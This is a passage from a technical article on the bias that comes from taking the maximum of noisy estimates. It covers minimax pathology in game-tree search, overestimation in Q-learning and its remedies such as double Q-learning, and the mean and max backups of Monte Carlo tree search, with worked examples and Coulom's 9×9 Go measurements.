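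Whether the overall error rises or falls depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose that the two moves' results are independent and that the proportion of lost positions is the same at every depth. A position is lost if both moves lose, so the proportion $L$ satisfies $L = (1-L)^2$, which gives 38.2%. In 14.6% of positions both moves win, and in 47.2% only one does. The average error after one ply is then 0.382 × 19% + 0.146 × 1% + 0.472 × 9%, or 11.7%. Repeating the calculation with the new error rates for won and lost positions gives 14.1% after two plies and 16.0% after three, so deeper search gives less reliable results even though the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth.

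Nau tested the idea on a playable game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid with a random 0 or 1 in each square. One player divides the board vertically and discards half, the other divides the rest horizontally and discards half, and they continue until one square is left. The player who made the last move wins if that square contains a 1. Nau used the number of 1s on the remaining board as the evaluator.

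He then kept the rules and the evaluator the same but changed how the board was filled, so that neighbouring positions became similar. He gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and put a 1 on a final square if the values along the path to it added up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their path then tend to have the same result, as they often do in chess.

For both games, Nau calculated how often the program picks the winning move in positions where one move wins and the other loses. The figures below are for positions 14 moves from the end. Random choice would give 50%.

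| Depth in plies | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 95.4% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, the program plays worse as it searches deeper, until the search reaches the end of the game and the program plays perfectly. The evaluator is more accurate near the end. With a one-ply search, the program picks the winning move 58.8% of the time when 15 moves remain and 94.7% when three remain. Deeper searches therefore make worse choices even though they use much better scores.

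Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983) proved that a large number of moves per position leads to the same result, provided the evaluator's scores for neighbouring positions depend on each other only to a limited extent and every position has some chance of getting the highest possible score. As the search deepens, it becomes almost certain that all the moves at the root get that highest score, so the program has to pick one at random. Simulations agreed with the theorem even where its conditions did not hold exactly. With seven moves left and five options in each position, searching to depth 5 instead of depth 1 lowered the share of correct choices from 59.4% to 53.8% in Pearl's game, but raised it from 96.9% to 99.8% in the game with similar neighbouring positions.

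This loss of decision quality is a different problem from the bias in the scores. In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) distinguish evaluation accuracy, how close the backed-up scores are to the true values, from decision accuracy, the share of correct moves. In the king-and-rook endgame, deeper search improved decision accuracy, while evaluation accuracy stayed the same or got worse. In Pearl's game, deeper search lowers decision accuracy because the scores of winning and losing moves become nearly equal after many plies. An equal shift in every move's score could not cause this.

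Sadikov and colleagues believe that the bias explains why the mathematical models failed to show the benefit of minimax. This is plausible for Beal's result, which concerned the reliability of the scores, but it doesn't explain Nau's results, because he counted correct choices.

### Why games like chess mostly escape

Chess programs benefit from looking further ahead. Kaindl cites a tournament between versions of the program Belle that differed only in search depth, from three to eight plies. Each extra ply was worth about 250 rating points, or a score of about 80% against the shallower version. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply one by 16½ to 3½. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why deeper search helps in chess but not in Pearl's game.

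Beal, Bratko and Gams, and Nau pointed to the similarity of neighbouring positions. One move usually changes little on a chessboard, so a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions. In the win-and-loss model, this makes positions where every move wins or every move loses more common, and positions with one winning move rarer. The opponent then has several winning replies in many of the lost positions searched, and an error in scoring one of those replies does no harm if another is scored correctly. With the 10% error rate above and two winning replies to each of two losing moves, the error after two plies is about 2%.

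Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough, arguing that a player can ruin almost any position with one really bad move. Nguyen and Ramanujan give him some support, since they found many positions in which almost every alternative is a blunder. Kaindl replied that a full-width search tries bad moves at almost every ply, so in most of the positions it reaches, one side is already so far ahead that one more mistake does not matter. Both can be right if one mistake can ruin the positions that occur in well-played games but not most of the leaves below them.

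Pearl's explanation for why chess avoids the pathology was that many lines of play end early. A blunder can lead to immediate checkmate, which the program scores without error. For games like those in his model, he calculated that the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with every extra ply to prevent the pathology. When he let games end at random at every depth, the pathology disappeared without any such improvement. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* also attributes the pathology to the assumption that every game lasts equally long, which is untrue of most real games.

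Kaindl objected to Pearl's idea because finished games are too rare in chess search trees. In the trees searched by the program Merlin at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, usually fewer than 0.1% of the positions were finished games, and the share seldom reached 1%. Deeper search also helps when the program never reaches a finished game. Kaindl suggested broadening "trap" to include a forced loss of material, such as a queen, which a program that counts material can detect without searching as far as checkmate. Pearl's idea then fits chess much better, but it no longer depends on exact scores.

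A third explanation is that noise of a given size causes fewer misjudged wins and losses deeper in the tree. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) replaced the wins and losses of Beal's model with a continuous scale and added normally distributed noise of the same size at every depth. The pathology vanished, even though the model did not make neighbouring positions similar. In such a tree, positions near the root are close to undecided, while those further down are often clearly won or lost. The noise can easily turn a slight advantage into a slight disadvantage, but it rarely makes a clearly lost position look won. Beal's model could not show this effect because it assumed the same error rate at every depth.

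The number of possible scores matters because each max or min removes extreme scores. Luštrek found that with too few different scores, only two are left after a few plies, and the pathology returns. This happens faster when there are more moves per position, so games with more moves to choose from need a finer scale. Earlier studies disagreed about whether finer scores help. According to the review by Zuckerman and colleagues, Bratko and Gams and also Pearl concluded that finer scores did not prevent the pathology, whereas Scheucher and Kaindl found that they sharply reduced the error of deep searches. A likely reason is that finer scores help only if clearly won positions also get clearly higher scores, because extra steps in the scale add nothing if the chance of a serious mistake stays the same.

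These explanations are compatible. In *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) varied the number of moves, the fineness of the scores and the similarity of neighbouring positions together. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) did the same with larger simulations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* In both studies, the pathology was most likely with many moves, few possible scores and little similarity between neighbouring positions. Nau and colleagues also concluded that some other proposed causes, such as the number of reliably scored positions in the tree, were special cases of similarity. Of the three factors, similarity has the widest support.

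Looking further ahead can also lead to worse decisions in real games. Nau and colleagues found positions where this happened in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. In the chess endgames, it happened in 5.5 to 9.2% of positions, although deeper search was better overall. In the 8-puzzle, it happened in 19.7%. Kalah with a sufficiently large number of moves was the first real game in which the effect persisted throughout.

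Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game has positions where one ply of minimax increases the error, because a game that both players can win contains lost positions, and the error increases in exactly those. Their argument assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent. If an evaluator makes the same mistake about a position and its successors, searching helps and hurts it less. The argument still explains why deeper search can help on average in a game but hurt in particular positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan found a similar loss in Monte Carlo tree search, whose averages follow different rules from minimax values.

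## The same maximum inside Q-learning

In Q-learning, a program learns from experience which action to take in each situation. Every update takes the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies even though Q-learning does not build a search tree. Researchers have studied this bias in Q-learning since 1993, and many of the known remedies come from that work.

### How Q-learning updates its estimates

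The program, usually called an agent, is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. For each action in each state, it stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Here, the true value is the average total reward that perfect choices would bring. Monte Carlo tree search also uses $Q$, but for a different quantity, the average score of a move.

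Watkins introduced the method in his doctoral thesis in 1989. After each step, the agent changes its estimate by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

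The agent does not know the value of the new state, so it uses the highest of its estimates for the actions there. Suppose there are three actions, each with a true value of 0.7, and the agent's estimates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which are correct on average. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no immediate reward, the update target is 0.855 instead of 0.665. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update leaves the stored estimate 0.019 higher than the correct target would.

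### The error in a single update

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect for agents that store their estimates in a neural network or a similar model instead of a table, because such models always leave some error. They assumed that the new state has $n$ actions with the same true value, and that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-e$ and $+e$.

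The probability that one error lies below $x$ is $y = (x+e)/2e$, which runs from 0 to 1. Weighting each possible highest error by its probability gives

$$n\int_0^1 (2ey - e)\,y^{n-1}\,dy \;=\; e\left(\frac{2n}{n+1} - 1\right) \;=\; e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The highest of $n$ such errors lies on average $n/(n+1)$ of the way from $-e$ to $+e$. The average overestimate is therefore a third of $e$ with two actions, two thirds with five, and 94% with 30, and it can never exceed $e$. The target multiplies this overestimate by the discount factor.

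If the best action leads the others by more than $2e$, the error ranges do not overlap, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less bias in games, since often only a few moves are good. The chess measurements by Nguyen and Ramanujan support this only in part, because chess also has many positions in which few of the alternatives are blunders. In a lost position, all moves have the same true value, so taking the maximum produces the full bias.

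### How accurate the estimates must be in a long task

Thrun and Schwartz also worked out when the bias should stop an agent from learning. Their agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal $L$ steps away. Because of the discount, the correct values rise step by step along the path, and the agent finds its way by following the rise. Near the start, neighbouring values differ by only $\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L$. If the later values are correct but an update at the start adds more than this difference, the order of the values reverses. Dividing both sides by $\gamma$, learning should fail if

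$$\gamma^{L-2}(1-\gamma) \;<\; e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

A discount factor close to 1 makes neighbouring values almost equal, and a low one makes distant rewards almost worthless, so the left side is largest in between, at $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$. For a task of 60 steps, this is 0.983, and the left side is 0.0063. With five actions, $e$ must then be below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward. For ten steps and the same number of actions, the limit on $e$ is 0.065.

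In their experiments, a simulated robot with five possible movements had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the method that worked best, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

The bound depends on the discount. Chess and Go count only the final result and have no discount, so the limit of 0.00943 does not apply to them, although the bias in a single update does. Thrun and Schwartz also assumed independent errors and noted that real errors usually depend on each other in ways that are hard to quantify.

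### One set of estimates to choose, another to score

Random rewards can also cause errors, even if the agent stores its estimates in an exact table. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed this with roulette. The agent can choose among 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing, which is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updating every estimate, ordinary Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67.

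Q-learning overrated the bets by almost the same amount. This would have been harmless if the agent had only been choosing among bets, but walking away has an exact value of 0, so the agent preferred to keep gambling. A minimax program makes a similar mistake when it compares the exact score of a draw with inflated scores.

The error lasted so long because the agent reuses its estimates in later targets. The learning rate in this experiment was one divided by the number of updates, so each estimate was the average of all its past targets. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error shared by all the bets returns in the next target at 95% of its size. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.05}$ after $n$ rounds, so over half of an early error remains after 100,000 rounds. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the estimates came down to about $9.60, still far too high.

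Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two tables of estimates, A and B, and to update one of them at random after each step. To update table A, the agent looks up the best action in the new state according to A, but uses B's estimate of that action in the target:

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q_B(s', a^*) - Q_A(s,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a').$$

Suppose table A has the estimates from the earlier example, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and table B has 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 for the same actions. Table A selects the first action, and B scores it at 0.6. This score is 0.1 too low, whereas A's own score is 0.2 too high. Since the tables learn from separate experiences, B's errors average to zero over many repetitions.

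Double Q-learning learned the roulette task much faster than ordinary Q-learning. It also chose clearly better actions in a small grid world with very noisy rewards, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer to the correct 0.36.

### Overestimation in Atari games

The Deep Q-Network (DQN) combines Q-learning with a large neural network and reached human-level scores in many Atari video games in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) showed that taking the maximum causes overestimation whatever the source of the estimation errors.

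Their theorem concerns a state with $n$ actions of equal true value. The errors of the estimates add up to zero but are not all zero, and the average of their squares is $C$. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n-1}}.$$

To prove the bound, let $M$ be the highest error, and let $p$ of the errors be positive. Since the errors add up to zero, $p$ is at most $n-1$. The positive errors add up to at most $pM$, so the sizes of the negative ones also add up to at most $pM$. The squares of the positive errors then total at most $pM^2$, and those of the negative errors at most $p^2M^2$. All the squares together total $nC$, so $nC \le p(p+1)M^2 \le (n-1)nM^2$, and therefore $M \ge \sqrt{C/(n-1)}$.

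With five actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the highest estimate is at least 0.05 too high. It is exactly 0.05 too high if four errors are +0.05 and the fifth is −0.2. The general proof for the optimizer's curse gives an average over many draws of the noise, but this theorem holds for every single set of estimates. It does not require independent errors, but it does require the errors to cancel out across the actions, so it doesn't cover any error they share. The typical overestimate rises with the number of actions, while the bound falls because it describes the arrangement of errors that gives the smallest overestimate.

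To measure the bias, van Hasselt and colleagues let the trained DQN play and compared its average estimate with the discounted reward it collected. They therefore measured the bias relative to the value of the agent's own play, not of perfect play. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games tested, by widely varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates rose enormously, and the agent's score dropped when the rise began. In Pong the estimates were slightly too high, but the agent played optimally.

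Double DQN makes a small change to DQN, which already computes its targets with an older copy of its network, refreshed at intervals. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy scores it. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, and Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the rewards it collected. Because the two versions differed only in how they computed the target, the experiment is good evidence that the bias can harm decisions.

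The older copy resembles the current network, so the two make many of the same mistakes and some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) therefore trained two sets of estimates on different samples of the agent's experience, each using the other to score its choices. Compared with Double DQN, they report less overestimation, better results in 47 of 57 Atari games, and 11% more computing time in the standard version.

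### The opposite error

A double estimator is unbiased if all actions are equally good, but it is too low on average if they are not. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and noise makes the agent choose the worse one 20% of the time. The second set of estimates is correct on average for both actions, so the average result is 0.8 rather than the true maximum of 1.

The double estimator's shortfall is always the average regret of its choice, so the figures for Smith and Winkler's three options can also be used to compare it with taking the highest estimate. With no gap between the options, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average and the double estimate is correct. With a gap of 0.8, the highest estimate is 0.30 too high and the double estimate is 0.33 too low. With a gap of 1.4, the highest estimate is 0.12 too high and the double estimate is 0.27 too low. Of these three cases,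 the double estimator has the smaller average error only when there is no gap. These figures assume that each of its two sets of estimates is as noisy as the single set. If the two sets have to split the same data, the double estimate does worse.

Low estimates can also trap the agent. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the second state, the agent receives 1 per step forever, which is worth 100. In the first state, it can move to the second, which is also worth 100, or stay and receive slightly more per step, which is worth 110 if it always stays. The noise in each update is uniform between −1 and +1.

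Suppose the agent currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying then looks worth 100.26, only 0.26 more than moving, and because of the noise the agent chooses to stay just 62% of the time. The average value of its choices is 100.16 again, so the estimate tends to remain there, although the correct value is 110. Ren and colleagues found a similar trap at 101.16 and a stable solution at the correct value.

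Ordinary Q-learning does no better in this example. In the second state it takes the higher of two equally good estimates, which adds 1/3 to every update. Each new target includes the stored value, so that value keeps rising until discounting cancels the addition, at 133.3 instead of 100. The first state settles at about 133.5, and the agent chooses the better action only about 60% of the time. Both calculations assume fresh noise of the same size in every update, even after long training, which makes the example harsher than most real tasks.

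Whether an estimate should err high or low depends on the task. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) gave an agent a choice between ending the task with a reward of 0 and entering a state with eight actions, whose noisy rewards all had the same average. When that average was slightly positive, ordinary Q-learning learned the right choice fastest because overestimation led it to enter the noisy state, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the average was slightly negative, double Q-learning learned the right choice fastest.

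They proposed a method that can be adjusted between the two. The agent keeps several sets of estimates, takes the lowest estimate of each action, and then picks the highest of these. For $k$ sets and the uniform errors of Thrun and Schwartz, the bias in one update is

$$\gamma e\,(1 - 2t), \qquad t = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j}{j + 1/k}.$$

With one set, this reduces to the earlier formula. With eight equally good actions and no discount, the bias is 0.78$e$ for one set, 0.40$e$ for two, 0.13$e$ for three and −0.06$e$ for four. The best number of sets depends on the number of actions and on how close their values are, and the agent does not know how close they are.

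Many methods for controlling robots and similar systems train two value networks and use the lower estimate. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) calculates that, for independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, this lowers the target by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 0.56$\sigma$. The higher of the two estimates is too high by the same amount. *VaDar* (2026) describes a group of value networks as the standard remedy for overestimation. It uses ten by default and combines their estimates by taking the average, the minimum or another rule.

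Having more actions makes both kinds of bias worse. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, in a simple task with $n$ equally good actions, the overestimate after $T$ rounds is at least of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{n \ln n / T}$. With more actions, each gets fewer tries (about $T/n$), so its estimate is noisier, and the maximum is taken over more estimates.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested tasks with 20 to 80 actions, each with an average reward of 0. Ordinary Q-learning's estimates were too high and double Q-learning's were too low, and both errors grew with the number of actions. Van Hasselt proved that a double estimator is unbiased if all the actions are equally good, so the low estimates need another explanation. They probably arose because the agent chose which actions to try. It soon abandons an action after bad luck, so a low estimate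 stays low, but it keeps trying an action with a high estimate, which corrects the error.

Li and colleagues take one table's $K$ best actions and use the other table's highest estimate among them. With $K = 1$ this is double Q-learning. With all actions allowed, each table takes the other's maximum, and the bias is positive. Somewhere in between, the bias is zero, but $K$ needs tuning. *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (Xue, Kudenko and Khosla, 2026) removes the maximum. Its agent also learns a value for each state from whatever happened next, and uses that value in the targets. Like a mean backup, this has the drawback that poor actions the agent tried also count toward the state's value. In ten Atari games, the method matched or beat seven others, including DQN and Double DQN.

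### How search differs from Q-learning

Q-learning stores an inflated value and uses it in later updates. In the two-state example, a bias of one third per update grew to 33. A game-tree search with a fixed evaluator can also pass an inflated score up the tree, but this does not change the evaluator, so it does not make later leaf scores less accurate.

Search can also correct a score faster than Q-learning can. When a program with max backups expands a leaf, the scores of the new positions completely replace the old one. A Q-learning agent moves its old estimate only part of the way toward a new target, and that target may contain the same mistake.

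Game-tree search resembles Q-learning when a program trains its evaluator on backed-up scores, because the inflated values then affect later scores. AlphaZero mostly avoids this by training its value network on the results of finished games. Search affects these results by selecting the moves, but its scores are not part of the value targets.

The number of players matters most for how the bias accumulates. Suppose that every update adds an average bias of $c$ in favour of whoever chooses. With one chooser, the next state's bias has the same sign, and the total settles at

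$$b = c + \gamma b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

In a two-player game, the next position belongs to the opponent, and its bias enters with the opposite sign:

$$b = c - \gamma b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{c}{1+\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and $c$ equal to one third, the total is 33.3 for one player and 0.17 for two.

The two players' biases cancel only if they are equally large. If White's updates add more than Black's, the difference grows with every pair of moves and, without a discount, keeps growing until the game ends. In the king-and-rook endgame, White has up to 22 moves and Black at most eight. With uniform errors and equally good moves, White's updates would add 0.91$e$ and Black's 0.78$e$, a difference of 0.14$e$ in White's favour every two plies.

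In both Q-learning and game-tree search, trying an overrated action can expose the error. Van Hasselt points out that Q-learning benefits if the agent tends to take the actions it rates highest, because it then collects more evidence about the overrated ones. In a game tree, examining an overrated move may reveal an opponent's reply that refutes it. Underrated actions can stay underrated, because an agent or search that avoids them learns little more about them. Extra tries also do not help if the new evidence has the same error, as in roulette, where the target was still inflated after 100,000 updates for every bet.

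### Training a value network on one-step maximums

The two-player formula predicts that a program could train its evaluator on max backups without the runaway values seen in Q-learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained networks this way and compared them with exact values.

Their program plays against itself. In every position it reaches, a value network scores, from the opponent's viewpoint, the position after each legal move. The program reverses the signs of these scores and uses the highest as the training target for the current position. It then plays the highest-scoring move, or sometimes a random one so that it sees more kinds of position. It does no deeper search during training, and its targets contain the same kind of maximum that causes overestimation in Q-learning.

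Boige and colleagues compared this method with their own version of AlphaZero, which used the same kind of network, the same number of training positions and between 32 and 512 simulations per move. Their main tests used Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could calculate three errors exactly:

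- the value error, which is the average distance between the network's score and the true value, whatever its sign
- the regret of the chosen moves
- the share of games against the perfect solver in which the program got a worse result than the opening position allowed.

The network trained on maximums had a lower value error in both games than AlphaZero with any number of simulations, and the gap widened during training. None of its 20 runs per game diverged. The network's output was unbounded, so nothing in its design prevented runaway values like those Thrun and Schwartz saw.

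In Connect Four, choosing moves by looking one ply ahead gave a regret close to that of the strongest versions of AlphaZero. In Hex, both the regret and the share of spoiled games were lower than for every AlphaZero version. In direct matches against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, scored from −1 to +1, the new program averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero.

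Better scores do not always lead to better moves, so Boige and colleagues also kept AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search and policy prior and replaced only the value network that scored the leaves. The program then spoiled fewer games against the perfect solver, at every number of simulations and in both games. Since nothing else changed, the improvement must come from the new values. A minimax search without a policy prior also played better with them.

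The researchers repeated the exchange in Othello and 9×9 Go, where no practical solver exists. The new program's opponent was MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero-style program, running 200 simulations per move. The new program lost to MiniZero when looking only one ply ahead, but MiniZero became stronger when its search used the new program's values.

Boige and colleagues suggest that the alternating signs may explain why training was so stable, but they call this a hypothesis, and their measurements cannot test it. Their value error averages absolute differences, so it is the same for a network that is always 0.1 too high as for one that is 0.1 too high in half the positions and 0.1 too low in the rest. Neither the main results nor the appendices report an average signed error. The sign can't be inferred from the regret either, because a constant bias does not change the regret.

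The lower value error could also have other causes. AlphaZero learned from the results of self-play games that included deliberately random moves. The new method is trained to estimate the value under perfect play, which is the standard the test used. Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves and this version of Hex at most 49, and the exact results at the end of each game limit how far a bias can grow.

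Measuring the average signed error on the same test positions would help separate these explanations. If the signs do cancel, the scores should be slightly too high for the player to move, by about half the bias of a single update. The error should also not grow with distance from the end of the game.

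## How averaging in Monte Carlo tree search reduces the bias

Minimax search and Q-learning both take the highest of several noisy scores and drop the rest. Monte Carlo tree search with a mean backup averages all the scores, so a single wrong score has little influence. This removes much of the overestimation bias, especially early in a search. It also causes underestimation, because the average includes moves that a good player would not choose.

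### What the mean backup computes

A position's average includes its own first score, from the time when it was a leaf, and one score from each later simulation that continued with one of its moves. The average is therefore

$$\bar V(s) = \frac{v_0 + \sum_a N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)}{1 + \sum_a N(s,a)},$$

where $v_0$ is the first score, and $N(s,a)$ and $Q(s,a)$ are again the visit count and average of move $a$.

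The table shows an invented position with three moves and 100 visits.

| | Visits | Average score | Visits × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score of the position | 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Move A | 60 | +0.20 | +12.00 |
| Move B | 25 | +0.10 | +2.50 |
| Move C | 14 | −0.10 | −1.40 |
| Total | 100 | | +13.20 |

A mean backup gives the position a value of 0.132, and a max backup gives it 0.20, the average of move A. The gap of 0.068 is the sum of every other entry's share of the visits times its distance from the best average. Move C has fewer visits than B but adds more to the gap, because its average is three times as far below A's as B's is.

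The gap depends on how the search distributes its visits. If the averages stay the same but A has 940 of 1,000 visits, B has 40 and C has 19, the mean is 0.190.

### How the errors cancel

In the minimax example at the start, one leaf with a score 1.1 too high determined both White's move and the reported score. If a position's value were instead the mean over 100 visits, one of which reached that leaf, the error would raise the value by only 0.011.

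If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scores has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example with 30 equal chess moves and errors of 5 percentage points, averaging the scores of 100 leaves below each move reduces the overestimate from 10.2 points to about 1. The optimizer's curse remains because the averages are still noisy.

Averaging helps only if there are enough leaves. In the minimax example, each of White's moves has two leaves. If both leaves get the same weight, move A averages +0.10 and move C averages +0.15, so White would still play C and lose.

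Silver and colleagues used this argument to explain why AlphaZero could combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network can represent more than a handwritten formula but may also make unexpected errors. They argued that these errors tend to cancel in the average over a large subtree, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest ones to the root. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. AlphaZero's strength fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its evaluator and policy prior as well as its backup.

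Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. An error shared by all the evaluations below a move stays in the average no matter how many leaves the search adds. The next section covers this problem.

### Coulom's measurements in 9×9 Go

The best-known comparison of backups is in Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, one of the papers that introduced the method in 2006. His program, Crazy Stone, played 9×9 Go. It scored leaves with random playouts guided by a few heuristics, and recorded the final margin in points.

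Coulom sampled 1,500 positions from games that the program had played against itself. He searched each position for 524,288 simulations and recorded its value whenever the number of simulations doubled. He compared the mean and max backups with two others:

- The robust max takes the value of the move with the most simulations, which is usually also the highest-rated one.
- The mixed backup, which Coulom developed for Crazy Stone, is a weighted average of the robust max and the mean.

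The reference for each value was the mixed backup's value after twice as many simulations, so the errors below measure the distance from a longer search by the same program, not from the true value. If random playouts misjudge a position equally in both searches, that error does not appear in the table.

The first number in each cell is the average error in points, where a plus sign means the estimate is too high for the player to move. The number in brackets is the typical error, the square root of the average squared error.

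| Simulations | Mean | Max | Robust max | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 (6.44) | +37.00 (41.70) | +35.30 (39.60) | −1.43 (5.29) |
| 512 | −5.84 (7.56) | +12.70 (14.90) | +11.90 (13.90) | −1.70 (4.08) |
| 2,048 | −3.15 (4.38) | +5.37 (6.72) | +4.91 (6.11) | +0.77 (2.63) |
| 8,192 | −0.62 (2.23) | +1.47 (2.78) | +1.07 (2.42) | +0.32 (1.85) |
| 32,768 | −0.52 (2.15) | +0.10 (2.19) | −0.12 (2.26) | −0.02 (1.93) |
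| 65,536 | −0.50 (2.03) | +0.23 (1.83) | +0.01 (1.88) | +0.01 (1.70) |
| 262,144 | −0.58 (1.85) | +0.25 (1.49) | +0.07 (1.51) | −0.02 (1.39) |

With 128 simulations, the max backup was too high by 37 points, almost half the board, while the mean was too low by 3.3 points. A 9×9 board has up to 81 legal moves, so many moves had only one or two playouts, and the max backup took its value from the one with the luckiest results. The robust max was hardly better, because the visit counts were still too similar to identify a reliable move.

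The mean backup had a smaller typical error than the max backup up to 32,768 simulations, and a larger one from 65,536 onwards. By then, each leading move had so many playouts that luck raised the max only a little, while the mean was still about half a point too low.

The mean appears to get worse between 128 and 512 simulations only because the reference also changes. All the average errors cover the same positions, so adding up the mixed backup's changes from one doubling to the next gives each value's distance from the final value, after 524,288 simulations. Measured this way, the mean is 5.2 points too low after 128 simulations, 4.2 after 512, 2.4 after 2,048 and 0.9 after 8,192, and then stays between 0.5 and 0.6 points too low. The max backup starts 35 points too high and comes within 0.3 points of the final value after 16,384 simulations.

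The mean probably stopped improving because of how Crazy Stone chose moves. The program gave every move a minimum share of the simulations, even when the move looked hopeless. By Coulom's formula, these minimum shares add up to about a tenth of all simulations, so about a tenth of the average always came from moves that were probably inferior.

The mixed backup had the lowest typical error at almost every number of simulations. It relies mainly on the mean in small searches, counting it as 162 extra simulations of the best move. For example, if 500 of a position's 1,000 simulations went to the best move, which is worth 12 points, and the overall mean is 8 points, the mixed value is (500 × 12 + 162 × 8) / 662, or about 11.0 points. Beyond 1,296 simulations, the mean's weight grows in proportion to the number of simulations.

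However, the experiment favours the mixed backup, because Coulom tuned it so that its value after one search would match its value after a search twice as long, and he measured the errors the same way. The comparison between the mean and the max is more reliable, because he tuned neither. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) treats Coulom's result as well known and proposes another compromise between mean and max, the power mean, which a later section describes. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) also uses the power mean.

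### Why the average is too low for the player to move

The mean backup would be too low even with a perfect evaluator. Suppose a position has two moves with true values of +0.5 and 0, and the search has visited the better one 70 times and the other 30 times. The mean is 0.35, but the position is worth 0.5 because the player can choose the better move.

The search can identify the weaker move only by visiting it, and the scores from those visits stay in the average afterwards. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, point out that the average is an unbiased estimate of the result for a player who picks each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits. The shortfall of 0.15 in the example is that player's average regret.

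Coulom gives a second reason. Suppose the program has searched two moves equally and estimates both at 0, but each true value may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of 1. The better of the two is worth 0.56 on average, as in the earlier table of highest errors. Any weighted average of the two estimates is 0, even if each move is weighted by its chance of being the better one. The average leaves out what the player can gain by searching further before choosing.

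### Why the opponent's moves have the opposite effect

When an average underestimates a position's value to the opponent, it overestimates the move that led there. Suppose White plays a move to which Black has one strong reply, worth +0.6 to Black, and one weak reply, worth −0.2 to Black. If 60 visits went to the strong reply and 40 to the weak one, Black's average is +0.28 instead of +0.6. White therefore rates the move at −0.28 instead of −0.6, which is 0.32 too high even though every leaf score was correct.

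Averaging pushes the estimate in opposite directions at successive levels of the tree. White's weaker moves lower White's average at the root, and Black's weaker replies raise the averages of White's moves. In Coulom's Go positions, the net effect was to underestimate the position's value for the player to move. A move that only one reply refutes can still look too good until the search has concentrated on that reply.

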